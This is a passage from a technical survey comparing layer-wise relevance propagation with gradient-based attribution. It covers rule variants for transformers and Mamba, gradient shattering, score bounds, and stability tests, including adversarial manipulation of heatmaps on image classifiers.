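In these networks, LRP-0 cannot be more robust than gradient × input in any sense, because the scores are the same numbers.

### Changing the local derivative

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this result to other activation functions. They keep the sum over paths but replace the slope of each activation function φ with another quantity, g. If g is the true slope, the result is the ordinary gradient. They prove that the ε-rule, with ε small enough to neglect, equals the input times a modified gradient with

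g = φ(z) / z

They prove a similar result for DeepLIFT, a propagation method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. With its Rescale rule, DeepLIFT multiplies the difference between the input and the baseline by a modified gradient with

g = (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the value of z on the baseline. This g is the average slope between the baseline and the actual input, so DeepLIFT can detect an effect that the slope at a single point misses.

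DeepLIFT and the ε-rule are both propagation methods on the same graph, but only DeepLIFT overcomes saturation in the neuron f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives g = (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2. The path has two weights of −1, so the score of x is 2 · (−1) · (1/2) · (−1) = 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients. The ε-rule divides the output at x = 2 by the input, which gives g = 0/(−1) = 0 and a score of zero, the same as with the gradient.

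The ε-rule differs from the gradient when the activation function is not a ReLU. For tanh at z = 2, the slope is 0.07, but φ(z)/z is 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so φ(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01 it is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to give meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid activations, and they suspect that these large ratios concentrate the relevance on a few inputs.

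The same experiments chose inputs at random and compared the sum of their scores with the change in output after setting them to zero. DeepLIFT's results were usually close to those of Integrated Gradients. On a shallow sentiment classifier that behaved almost linearly, all the methods agreed.

LRP software relies on the same connection. Ancona and colleagues replaced the slope of an activation function with φ(z)/z in five lines of TensorFlow code. The ordinary gradient routine then computes the LRP scores. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which runs LRP on the graph that a deep learning library builds for computing gradients.

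The γ-rule and the positive-only rule change the weights as well as the slopes, but they also sum products of local factors over paths. LRP therefore differs from the gradient in its choice of local factors, not in its use of a graph. Anyone who claims that propagation is more robust has to specify which rule they mean and where in the network it replaces the derivative.

### Why transformers need other rules

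Most large language models are transformers, which contain operations that ReLU networks lack. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains why these operations are a problem for gradient × input. If multiplying all the inputs by a positive number t multiplies the output by tᵏ, the gradient × input scores add up to k times the output.

A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, so its scores add up to the output. Dividing a vector by its length gives k = 0, because doubling the vector doesn't change the result, so the scores add up to zero. Multiplying two inputs together gives k = 2, so the scores add up to twice the output. Transformers normalise their activations with this kind of division at many points, and multiply computed values together in their attention heads and often in other layers.

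Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examined where gradient × input gains or loses relevance on its way through a transformer. They identified two main causes, normalisation and attention. For both, they proposed making the operation linear by treating one factor, computed in the forward pass, as a constant in the backward pass. In code, this means calling `detach` on that factor and then running ordinary gradient × input. The method takes no more computation than gradient × input, and often less, because the backward pass follows fewer paths.

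### Freezing the denominator

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by the standard deviation, with a small constant ε added to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient × input multiplies the total relevance by

1 − Var / (Var + ε)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the total remains. The individual scores don't have to be small, but the positive and negative ones cancel almost completely.

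A simpler normalisation, which divides by the length of the input without subtracting a mean, shows how this happens:

y = x₁ / ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂²)

At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. Increasing x₁ increases both the numerator, which contributes 1/5 = 0.2 to the derivative, and the denominator, which contributes −3²/5³ = −0.072. The derivative is therefore 0.128, and the score of x₁ is 3 × 0.128 = 0.384. The input x₂ appears only in the denominator. Its derivative is −3 · 4/5³ = −0.096, and its score is 4 × −0.096 = −0.384. The two scores add up to 0, although the output is 0.6.

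Freezing the denominator turns the function into y = x₁/5. The scores become 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which add up to the output.

### Attention through the values only

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. An attention head lets a token take in information from other tokens. It computes a query from the token that receives the information, and a key and a value from each token that might supply it. Multiplying the query by a key gives a match score. The softmax function converts the match scores s₁, s₂, … into positive attention weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

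o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

In an attention head, a token can affect the output through its value, or through the query and keys that set the attention weights. Gradient × input follows both routes. Ali and colleagues show that the total relevance then changes by an amount that depends on the covariance between the match scores and the token representations. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the head computes the scores from those same representations.

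Their rule treats the attention weights aᵢ as constants, so the head becomes a linear layer with those weights. LRP-0 then divides the relevance among the values in proportion to aᵢvᵢ, and the queries and keys receive none.

With both repairs, the scores added up to nearly the output in the two models that Ali and colleagues checked, and they attribute the small gaps mainly to biases. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sums from plain gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

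Of the two repairs, freezing the normalisation denominators accounted for most of the gain in a test by Ali and colleagues. They started from a sentence of placeholders, restored the words from most to least relevant, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On short film reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. Freezing the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing the denominators raised it to 0.907, and freezing both gave 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, freezing attention alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911, while freezing both raised it to 0.939.

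### Attention through the softmax as well

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that freezing the attention weights makes it impossible to score the queries and keys. Their method keeps the frozen denominators but sends relevance through the whole attention head. At the product aᵢvᵢ, half of the relevance goes to the value and half to the attention weight. The weights' half then passes through the softmax by the rule

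R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

AttnLRP then divides the relevance of each match score equally between the query and the key. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the softmax rule is gradient × input applied to that one layer. AttnLRP is therefore closer to the gradient at this layer than the version with frozen attention.

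A head with two tokens, whose values are 2 and 6 and whose match scores are 1.10 and 0, shows how the treatments differ. The softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. With frozen weights, each value gets a relevance of 1.5. With AttnLRP, each value and each attention weight gets 0.75. Passing the weights' relevance back through the softmax then gives the first match score 1.10 · (0.75 − 0.75 · 1.5) = −0.41 and the second 0.

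The score is negative because the first token's high match score lowers the output by shifting attention toward the smaller value. If that match score were 0, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would rise to 4. The frozen version does not show this effect.

AttnLRP gives up conservation to get this information, so the scores in the example add up to 1.09 instead of 3. Achtibat and colleagues accept the loss because a softmax returns equal positive weights even when every match score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. They treat that part as a bias, which absorbs relevance. Some earlier versions of LRP assigned all the relevance to the match scores and then, in the next step, divided by those scores even when they were close to zero. On a question about an early Everest expedition, this produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and from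 frozen attention stayed between −4 and 4.

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means a more faithful attribution. For the language model LLaMa 2-7b on Wikipedia text, gradient × input scored 0.18, Integrated Gradients 4.05, LRP with frozen attention 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93.

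For an image transformer, the treatment of attention mattered much less. With frozen attention, switching the linear layers from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, also with the γ-rule, scored 6.19, so nearly all of the improvement came from the rule for linear layers.

### Activation functions and gates

Many newer networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. One of them is SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid:

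y = x · σ(x)

At x = 2, the SiLU activation x·σ(x) outputs 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18 because the derivative also counts the change in σ(x). *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) treats σ(x) as a constant when differentiating, which lowers the score to 1.76. This is the identity rule, which assigns all the relevance of an activation function's output to its input. AttnLRP uses the same rule.

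The frozen σ(x) is also φ(x)/x, the factor Ancona and colleagues derived for the ε-rule. It always lies between 0 and 1, so SiLU doesn't cause the huge scores that occur with a plain sigmoid activation.

MambaLRP is designed for Mamba, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward in a running state. At each step, the network computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

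Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ the state and yₜ the output. Mamba also computes the coefficients Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the input, so what it keeps and discards depends on the input. As with attention, the input affects the output in a second way, here through the coefficients, and gradient × input doesn't conserve relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues freeze all three coefficients.

Mamba then multiplies the result by a gate, another value computed from the input. With the other factors frozen, both sides of the product are linear in the input, so the gradient × input attributions sum to twice the output. For example, if y = x · x and x = 3, the output is 9 and the derivative is 6, so gradient × input gives 18.

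The half rule corrects this by freezing half of the product:

y = ½ · (x · x) + ½ · [x · x], where the value in square brackets is frozen

The derivative is now 3 and the score is 9, equal to the output. Freezing one of the two factors would also give 9 here, because both are x. The two rules can give different scores when the factors come from different inputs. For y = u · v at (3, 3), freezing v gives u a score of 9 and v a score of 0, while the half rule gives each 4.5.

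Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed each repair in turn and measured faithfulness with the same kind of area score. The columns on the right show the results for a language model classifying film reviews and an image model classifying photographs.

| Version of MambaLRP | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the identity rule for SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
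| Without the half rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen instead of the half rule | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without frozen state coefficients | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the coefficients mattered most, and the identity rule made little difference. Freezing the gate conserves relevance, as the half rule does, but it scored lower on both tasks than leaving the doubling in place, so conservation alone is not enough to make a repair good.

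The next table sets out the repairs for transformers and Mamba together.

| Component | Problem with gradient × input | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Scores nearly cancel | Freeze the denominator |
| Attention | Total changes because the weights depend on the input | Freeze the weights, or divide relevance equally and continue through the softmax |
| SiLU and similar functions | Derivative includes the change in the multiplier | Identity rule |
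| Gate | Total doubles | Half rule |
| Mamba's state coefficients | Total changes because the coefficients depend on the input | Freeze the coefficients |

All of these methods can be computed as gradient × input with altered local derivatives. Arras and colleagues prove this for both treatments of attention, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same form to compute LRP scores for a transformer in a single backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies the altered derivatives to components inside language models.

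### What freezing leaves out

The backward pass treats a frozen factor as constant, but in the network itself the factor changes with the input. The scores therefore describe a simpler function that agrees with the network at the given input but can respond differently when that input changes.

In the normalisation example, the simpler function is x₁/5, which doesn't contain x₂, so freezing gives x₂ a score of 0. But x₂ does affect the true output, though only through the denominator. Setting it to zero raises the output from 0.6 to 1, so its effect is −0.4, and gradient × input comes close with a score of −0.384. Freezing is more accurate for x₁. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, which matches the frozen score of 0.6 exactly, while gradient × input gives only 0.384.

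Propagation with frozen attention leaves out each token's influence on the attention weights. A token may matter mainly because it directs a head toward another token, as a question word might direct it toward the answer. With the weights frozen, all the relevance at that head goes to the tokens whose values the head reads, and none to the token that directed it there. The directing token can still get relevance through other parts of the network.

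Rezaei Jafari and colleagues faced the same problem with Mamba's gate. They chose not to restore conservation by freezing the other factor, the output of the running state, because that branch carries information across long distances in the text. Freezing it could remove that information from the explanation.

Arras and colleagues describe LRP and gradient methods as incomplete in different ways. LRP simplifies the network to account for the output's value, while gradient methods keep the network intact but don't explain that value.

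But following more routes doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In the two-token head, the AttnLRP score of −0.41 for the first match score has the right sign but is less than half the size of the true effect, −1. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that frozen attention agreed better than AttnLRP with the effects of removing individual words.

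## The argument that propagation gives more stable scores

When proponents call propagation more robust, they usually mean its scores are more stable. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that LRP does not rely on gradients and so "does not suffer from problems such as gradient shattering and explanation discontinuities". They contrast it with sensitivity analysis, which scores inputs by the size of their derivatives. They acknowledge that averaging gradients over nearby inputs, or integrating them along a path, overcomes some of these problems.

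The reason they give is too broad. LRP-0 equals gradient × input in any ReLU network without biases, so there it has exactly the same discontinuities. The argument has to be about particular propagation rules, and it then needs three premises:

1. The gradient of a deep ReLU network changes abruptly from one input to the next.
2. Some propagation rules remove these jumps.
3. The same rules keep the scores within limits that do not depend on the size of the network's weights.

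### How gradients shatter

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the boundary between two linear regions. These jumps matter little if the gradients on either side are similar. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) tested this on networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled Brownian motion, so neighbouring inputs had similar values. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

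They also derived the rate at which the resemblance disappears. The gradient is a sum over paths, and a path counts only if every neuron on it is active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so any correlation between the gradients at two inputs comes from the paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. Of the neurons active for one input, half are then active for the other. The shared fraction of paths halves with each layer, and after L layers the correlation is

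1/2ᴸ

For 24 layers, this is about 0.00000006.

Skip connections slow the decay by adding a layer's input to its output, which lets a signal bypass the layer. In the simplest version of the model, the layer still contributes 1 to the variance of the gradient and 1/2 to the covariance between the two inputs, and the bypass adds 1 to both. With each layer, the variance doubles and the covariance grows by a factor of 3/2, so the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ, or 0.001 for 24 layers.

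This is still exponential decay. With batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations across a batch of examples, the correlation falls only as 1/(s√L), where s is a factor by which the designer shrinks what each layer adds. For a network of 100 layers, the model predicts a typical correlation of 0.7 when s = 0.1 and 0.1 when s = 1.

Transformers have skip connections around their attention and feed-forward layers, so the exponential rate for plain networks does not apply to them. The slower rate does not automatically apply either, because Balduzzi and colleagues prove it for fully connected ReLU networks with batch normalisation, whereas transformers normalise each token's activations separately. Many transformers also use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, whose gradients can change steeply but have no true jumps.

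The theorem also describes untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theorem's assumption about active neurons does not fit every untrained network either. In a deep plain network without batch normalisation, they found that the neurons in layer 50 were active either for all inputs or for none. A neuron that is always active acts as a linear neuron and causes no jumps.

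A more important gap for stability is that the theorem compares inputs that share only half of their active neurons, whereas stability concerns nearly identical inputs. If 99% of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other, the same counting of paths gives a correlation of 0.99ᴸ after L layers, which is still 0.61 after 50 layers. With 90% overlap, it is 0.005. How badly the gradient shatters between nearly identical inputs therefore depends on how many neurons switch on or off, which researchers have to measure in trained networks. The video test by Samek and colleagues shows that the problem can survive training, at least in VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

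### Where the jump comes from and how a rule removes it

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the second premise with the maximum network:

f = 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The network outputs 1.01 for both (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). At (1.01, 1.00), the three hidden neurons have the values 0.01, 0 and 2.01, and their relevances are 0.005, 0 and 1.005. At (1.00, 1.01), the first two neurons swap values and relevances, and the third stays the same. LRP-0 and the positive-only rule give the same relevances up to this layer, and these barely change between the two inputs.

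The rules differ in the last step. At (1.01, 1.00), x₁ contributes 1.01 to the first neuron and x₂ contributes −1.00, so the two nearly cancel. LRP-0 divides the neuron's relevance of 0.005 by the sum of the contributions, 0.01, and multiplies the result by each contribution, which gives 0.505 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. The positive-only rule gives the full 0.005 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The table lists the share of x₁ first, then that of x₂.

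| Rule and input | From the two difference neurons | From the sum neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 at (1.01, 1.00) | 0.505 and −0.5 | 0.505 and 0.5 | 1.01 and 0 |
| LRP-0 at (1.00, 1.01) | −0.5 and 0.505 | 0.5 and 0.505 | 0 and 1.01 |
| Positive-only at (1.01, 1.00) | 0.005 and 0 | 0.505 and 0.5 | 0.51 and 0.50 |
| Positive-only at (1.00, 1.01) | 0 and 0.005 | 0.5 and 0.505 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

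The stability ratio is about 143 for LRP-0, and therefore for gradient × input, but about 1.4 for the positive-only rule. Under the positive-only rule, the scores are x₁ − x₂/2 and x₂/2 when x₁ is larger, and x₁/2 and x₂ − x₁/2 when x₂ is larger. The two pairs of formulas agree when x₁ = x₂, and the rule's stability ratio never exceeds √2.

The same reasoning works at any depth if the output is non-negative and no bias is positive. A neuron's activation is then never larger than the sum of its positive contributions, which is the denominator of the positive-only rule. As the denominator approaches zero, so do the neuron's activation and relevance, and no share can be larger than the neuron's relevance. Each step down is therefore continuous, so the whole pass is continuous.

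The γ-rule lies between LRP-0 and the positive-only rule. For two mirror-image inputs that close in on the tie, the ratio approaches

√2 · (1 + 1/γ)

This is 2.8 for γ = 1, about 7 for γ = 0.25 and 143 for γ = 0.01. Any positive γ removes the jump in this network, but a small γ replaces it with a steep slope.

The ε-rule also removes the jump, but its slope depends on the scale of the inputs. With ε = 0.01, the ratio near the tie is about 140 when both inputs are close to 1 and about 1,400 when both are close to 10. An ε that works well in one layer may therefore have little effect in a layer with larger activations.

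### Rules and networks that still jump

Montavon and colleagues recommend that developers force biases to be zero or negative during training. A network of one neuron shows what can happen otherwise:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

The positive-only rule leaves the bias out of its denominator, so the inputs receive all of the relevance even when they contribute almost none of the output. At (0.001, 0) the scores are 1.001 and 0, and at (0, 0.001) they are 0 and 1.001. The stability ratio is about 1,400, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach zero. Gradient × input is more stable in this network. Its scores are 0.001 and 0 at the first point and 0 and 0.001 at the second, which gives a ratio of only 1.4.

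Scores from the αβ-rule can jump even without biases. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with relevance R and input contributions of 1 and −0.001 passes on 2R and −R. If the second contribution shrinks from −0.001 to 0, that input's score jumps from −R to 0. This happens because the rule distributes negative relevance according to each input's share of the negative contributions, and the only negative contribution has a share of 100% however small it is.

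Max-pooling also makes the scores jump under the winner-take-all rule of Bach and colleagues. If a pooling layer takes the maximum of 1.01 and 1.00, the two inputs get scores of 1.01 and 0, and these scores swap when the values do. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations gives scores of 0.508 and 0.502 instead.

Whether LRP is continuous thus depends on both the rule and the network. For convolutional ReLU networks, an analyst can choose rules that meet the conditions. But an already trained network may have positive biases, which the analyst cannot remove without changing the network.

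### Limits on the size of the scores

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study stability by examining how large the scores can get. They write both the gradient and LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer. The entries are partial derivatives for the gradient and, for LRP, the fractions in which each neuron divides its relevance.

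Their main result concerns the αβ-rule, which they call LRP-β. A neuron with relevance R passes on totals of (1 + β)R and −βR, and the size of the weights affects only how the inputs divide them. If the pass starts with a relevance of 1 at the output, then n layers further down

- the positive scores add up to at most 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + β)ⁿ
- the negative scores add up to at least −2ⁿ⁻¹β(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

For β = 0, which is the positive-only rule, the result is stronger. Every score lies between 0 and 1, whatever the depth.

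The corresponding limit for the gradient of a ReLU network is proportional to the product of the norms (overall sizes) of all the weight matrices. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies the gradient by 1,024 but does not change the LRP-β scores. Binder and colleagues compare the effect of LRP-β to gradient clipping, which caps large gradients during training.

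Part of this advantage comes from LRP's starting value, which is normally the output f(x). Doubling the weights also multiplies f(x), and therefore every LRP score, by 1,024. Dividing the gradient × input scores by f(x) would remove the same factor from them. The rest of the advantage comes from limiting the effect of cancellation. The positive-only shares stay between 0 and 1, but gradient × input scores can be many times larger than the output when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

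The limits also grow quickly with depth if β is above zero. A neuron with negative relevance passes negative relevance to its positive contributions and positive relevance to its negative ones, so each total adds to the other at every layer. With β = 1, the range between the highest and lowest possible score is 3 · 4ⁿ⁻¹. For 16 layers, the depth of VGG-16, that is about three billion. A direct count gives a somewhat tighter limit, because each neuron passes on at most three times the absolute amount it received, but 3¹⁶ is still about 43 million. These limits hold whatever the network's weights are, but they are too loose to be of much use in predicting the scores in a real network.

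### Small denominators

The ε-rule has no limit of this kind that holds regardless of the weights. When the inputs' contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator is close to ε, and the fraction passed to an input is roughly that input's contribution divided by ε. Larger weights increase the contributions and therefore the fractions.

For the γ-rule, Binder and colleagues prove a limit that holds if, for every neuron with positive contributions, the negative contributions add up to less than √γ times the positive ones. With γ = 100, the negative total must be less than ten times the positive total. The neuron then passes on at most 1.11 times its relevance to the positive side and at most 0.11 times to the negative side. Over 16 layers, the range of possible scores is about 190,000, which is much smaller than for β = 1 but still far too wide to be informative.

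In a ReLU network without positive biases, every active neuron meets the condition for any γ above 1, because its positive contributions must outweigh its negative ones. This is not guaranteed in other networks, and Binder and colleagues did not check the condition in the networks they tested.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, encountered the problem in practice. When they applied the ε-rule to ResNet-50, divisions by small numbers accumulated over the layers until the computation overflowed. Only an ε above 1 prevented this, and the scores were then poor. The γ-rule also produced poor maps on that network. Their own method, R-LRP, drops the division by the sum of the contributions. For a fully connected layer with N inputs, the rule is

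Rⱼ = (1/N) · aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖRₖ

The rule contains only products and sums of continuous quantities, so its scores have no jumps in a fully connected ReLU network. In the maximum network at (1.01, 1.00), it gives 50.5% of the total score to x₁ and 49.5% to x₂.

The drawback is that R-LRP satisfies conservation only up to a factor that changes with the input. Doubling both inputs of the maximum network doubles the output but multiplies the R-LRP scores by eight, because the rule multiplies by the activations again at each layer. This repeated multiplication also changes the relative scores, since paths through strongly active neurons gain weight at every layer.

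Skip connections also reintroduce the division. R-LRP scores the two branches of a block separately, then rescales each so that its total at the bottom of the block matches its total at the top. Without this rescaling, Nyiri and Gibaru saw artefacts in the maps. The rescaling divides by a sum of scores, which can be close to zero when positive and negative scores cancel. R-LRP is therefore least protected against near-zero division in residual networks, where the ε-rule had failed.

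Nyiri and Gibaru call R-LRP more robust, but their evidence is about which pixels it selects. On photographs of cats and dogs, for example, a classifier given only the 15% of input values with the highest R-LRP scores was right 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the best of the other LRP rules.

### Averaging over altered copies

The limits on values have a practical use when analysts average attributions over several altered copies of an input. In medical imaging, they may vary the colours of a tissue sample to check that the explanation does not depend on the stain. SmoothGrad and its LRP counterpart, SmoothLRP, average over noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of copies m that is sufficient to bring an average score within t of its true mean with probability 1 − δ:

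m = (range of possible scores)² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

With the positive-only rule, the range is 1, so 185 copies are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for both LRP and the gradient, where m is the number of copies, and only the range differs.

But an error of 0.1 is too large for a heatmap. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, so the average pixel's share is about 0.00002. Guaranteeing an error no larger than that would take more than four billion copies. The inequality supports a comparison between methods, but the number of copies it requires is too large to use in practice.

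Binder and colleagues therefore also measured convergence. For each of 1,000 photographs, they averaged the maps from two separate sets of altered copies and computed the distance between the averages. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and the image transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. They presented a revised version at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

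The table gives results for ResNet-50 with 50 copies in each set, from the supplement to the revised *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. Each number is the median distance for gradient × input divided by the median distance for the LRP rule, so a number above 1 favours LRP. The last two columns show the results after scaling every average to the same length.

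| Rule | Noise | Colour changes | Noise, scaled | Colour changes, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only (β = 0) | 527.7 | 1,385.1 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| αβ-rule, β = 1 | 83.8 | 118.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1,000 | 488.4 | 109.4 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| γ-rule, γ = 100 | 363.9 | 55.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

Most of propagation's advantage comes from the scale of the scores. After scaling, the positive-only rule still converges several times faster than gradient × input. The γ-rule also converges several times faster under noise, but it is less stable than gradient × input under colour changes.

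LRP compares less well with the squared gradient. On ResNet-50 under noise, after scaling, the positive-only rule is better by a factor of only 1.1, and with β = 1 the LRP averages are twice as far apart as the squared gradient's. With the γ-rule on the image transformer, the LRP averages are at least five times as far apart for both kinds of change.

The γ-rule results also differ greatly between the two versions of the work. In the 2025 version, the squared gradient's averages are 2,217 times as far apart as those of LRP for EfficientNet-V2-S under noise, with 25 copies, γ = 1,000 and no scaling. The 2026 supplement gives a factor of 0.9 for the same comparison, and 1,297 for a modified γ-rule that includes automatic tuning. LRP's advantage can therefore disappear or return depending on the details of the rule, which makes it hard to attribute to propagation itself.

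In the supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the most relevant parts of 1,000 photographs first. Faithfulness worsened if β was too high or γ too low. Those settings also have the loosest limits on the scores, so up to a point the same choice of rule helps with both stability and faithfulness. However, the positive-only rule, which has the tightest limits, is not necessarily the best choice, because it can give a positive score to an input that lowers the output.

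### Limits on values and limits on change

Even a tight limit on the scores does not make them stable, because it caps the size of a jump without preventing one. The winner-take-all rule for max-pooling keeps every share between 0 and 1, yet an arbitrarily small change can move all the relevance from one input to the other.

Averaging a score over noisy copies of the input limits how quickly the average can change. If the score always lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the exact average changes by at most about 0.4/σ per unit of change in the input, however abruptly the original score jumps. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.8. The winner-take-all rule reaches this limit at a tie, so no lower limit holds for all such scores.

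This gives smoothed LRP with the positive-only rule a guarantee that does not depend on the network's weights or depth, provided that the relevance starts at 1. The Lipschitz bound for SmoothGrad has the same form, with the network's largest gradient in place of the upper limit of 1. With smoothing, neither method has jumps, and the only theoretical advantage of propagation is a smaller constant in the bound. Propagation also loses its speed advantage, because SmoothLRP, like SmoothGrad, needs a forward and a backward pass for every noisy copy of the input.

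## Tests on image classifiers: small shifts, noise and deliberate changes

A propagation rule can be continuous in theory and still produce unstable attribution maps in a trained network, so its stability has to be measured. The choice of gradient method to compare it with matters as much as the measurement, because the raw gradient is easy to improve on, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are harder. Researchers ran several stability tests between 2017 and 2021, on networks that are now old, and only some of the tests included either of these two methods.

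### A digit that moves across the image

In the 2017 moving-digit test, Montavon and colleagues compared LRP, using the positive-only rule in the hidden layers, with the squared gradient and gradient × input. As the handwritten "2" moves from left to right, a steady method should gradually shift its score from the left quarters of the image to the right ones. Only LRP produced reasonably continuous score curves.

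The test uses only one digit and one small convolutional network, and it produces a set of curves without a stability score. Adding up the scores in each quarter also hides any fluctuation among the pixels within it. The test did not include SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, so the result favours LRP only over gradients taken at a single point.

LRP maps are not perfectly stable under shifts either. Montavon and colleagues report that the maps can contain artefacts when the classifier's first-layer filters are noisy or move across the image in large steps. They recommend shifting the image by a few pixels in each direction, computing a map for each version, shifting the maps back and averaging them. This can only help when LRP maps do not move exactly with the image, because otherwise the average would equal the original map. The averaging does for LRP roughly what SmoothGrad does for the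 gradient, and takes a similar amount of computation.

In Binder and colleagues' 2026 measurements on ResNet-50, LRP was more robust to random noise than gradient × input, though most of its advantage came from the scale of the scores.

### Small changes chosen to alter the map

A map that survives natural shifts may still fail when someone searches for the change that damages it most. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tested this on the image classifier VGG-16 with six methods, including the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP. For each method, they took 100 photographs and looked for barely visible changes that would make one photograph's map match that of an unrelated photograph.

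They succeeded with all six. For example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. The classifier gave every altered photograph the same label as before, and the median change in its class probabilities was around 0.001. The gradient was equally vulnerable on three other convolutional networks, and LRP was also vulnerable on a VGG-16 network trained on small photographs.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested LRP with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and a starting relevance of 1. This version has the tightest limits on its scores, but the relevance still moved to other pixels. VGG-16 may also fail to meet the conditions for continuity, because its training did not force the biases to be zero or negative.

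Dombrowski and colleagues plot their results for each method. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, give averages for 100 photographs, again on VGG-16. They measured how much each map's similarity to the target map increased from its starting value, so a larger increase means a less robust method. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods in the table, is a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as they are passed backward through the network.

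| Method | Increase in correlation with the target | Increase in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Average of gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

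LRP did worse than the plain gradient on both measures of similarity, and about the same as Integrated Gradients. The comparison with the gradient is not entirely fair, because the photographs used against LRP changed about 1.7 times as much as those used against the gradient. Equal changes might have narrowed or reversed the gap. SmoothGrad was not included because of the computation it requires.

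A second test changed the photograph to empty a square in the middle of the map, a goal that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had introduced in earlier work. LRP placed 37% of its relevance in that square before the change. Only about 1% of that amount was left afterwards, compared with 6% for the gradient and 4% for Integrated Gradients. The average of three methods kept 14%.

The average was more robust partly because the methods are vulnerable to different changes. When Rieger and Hansen used photographs altered to distort the guided backpropagation maps, the LRP maps changed much less than those maps did. Including propagation in an average can therefore add some robustness, even though propagation has no clear advantage alone.

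### Why curvature makes gradient maps fragile

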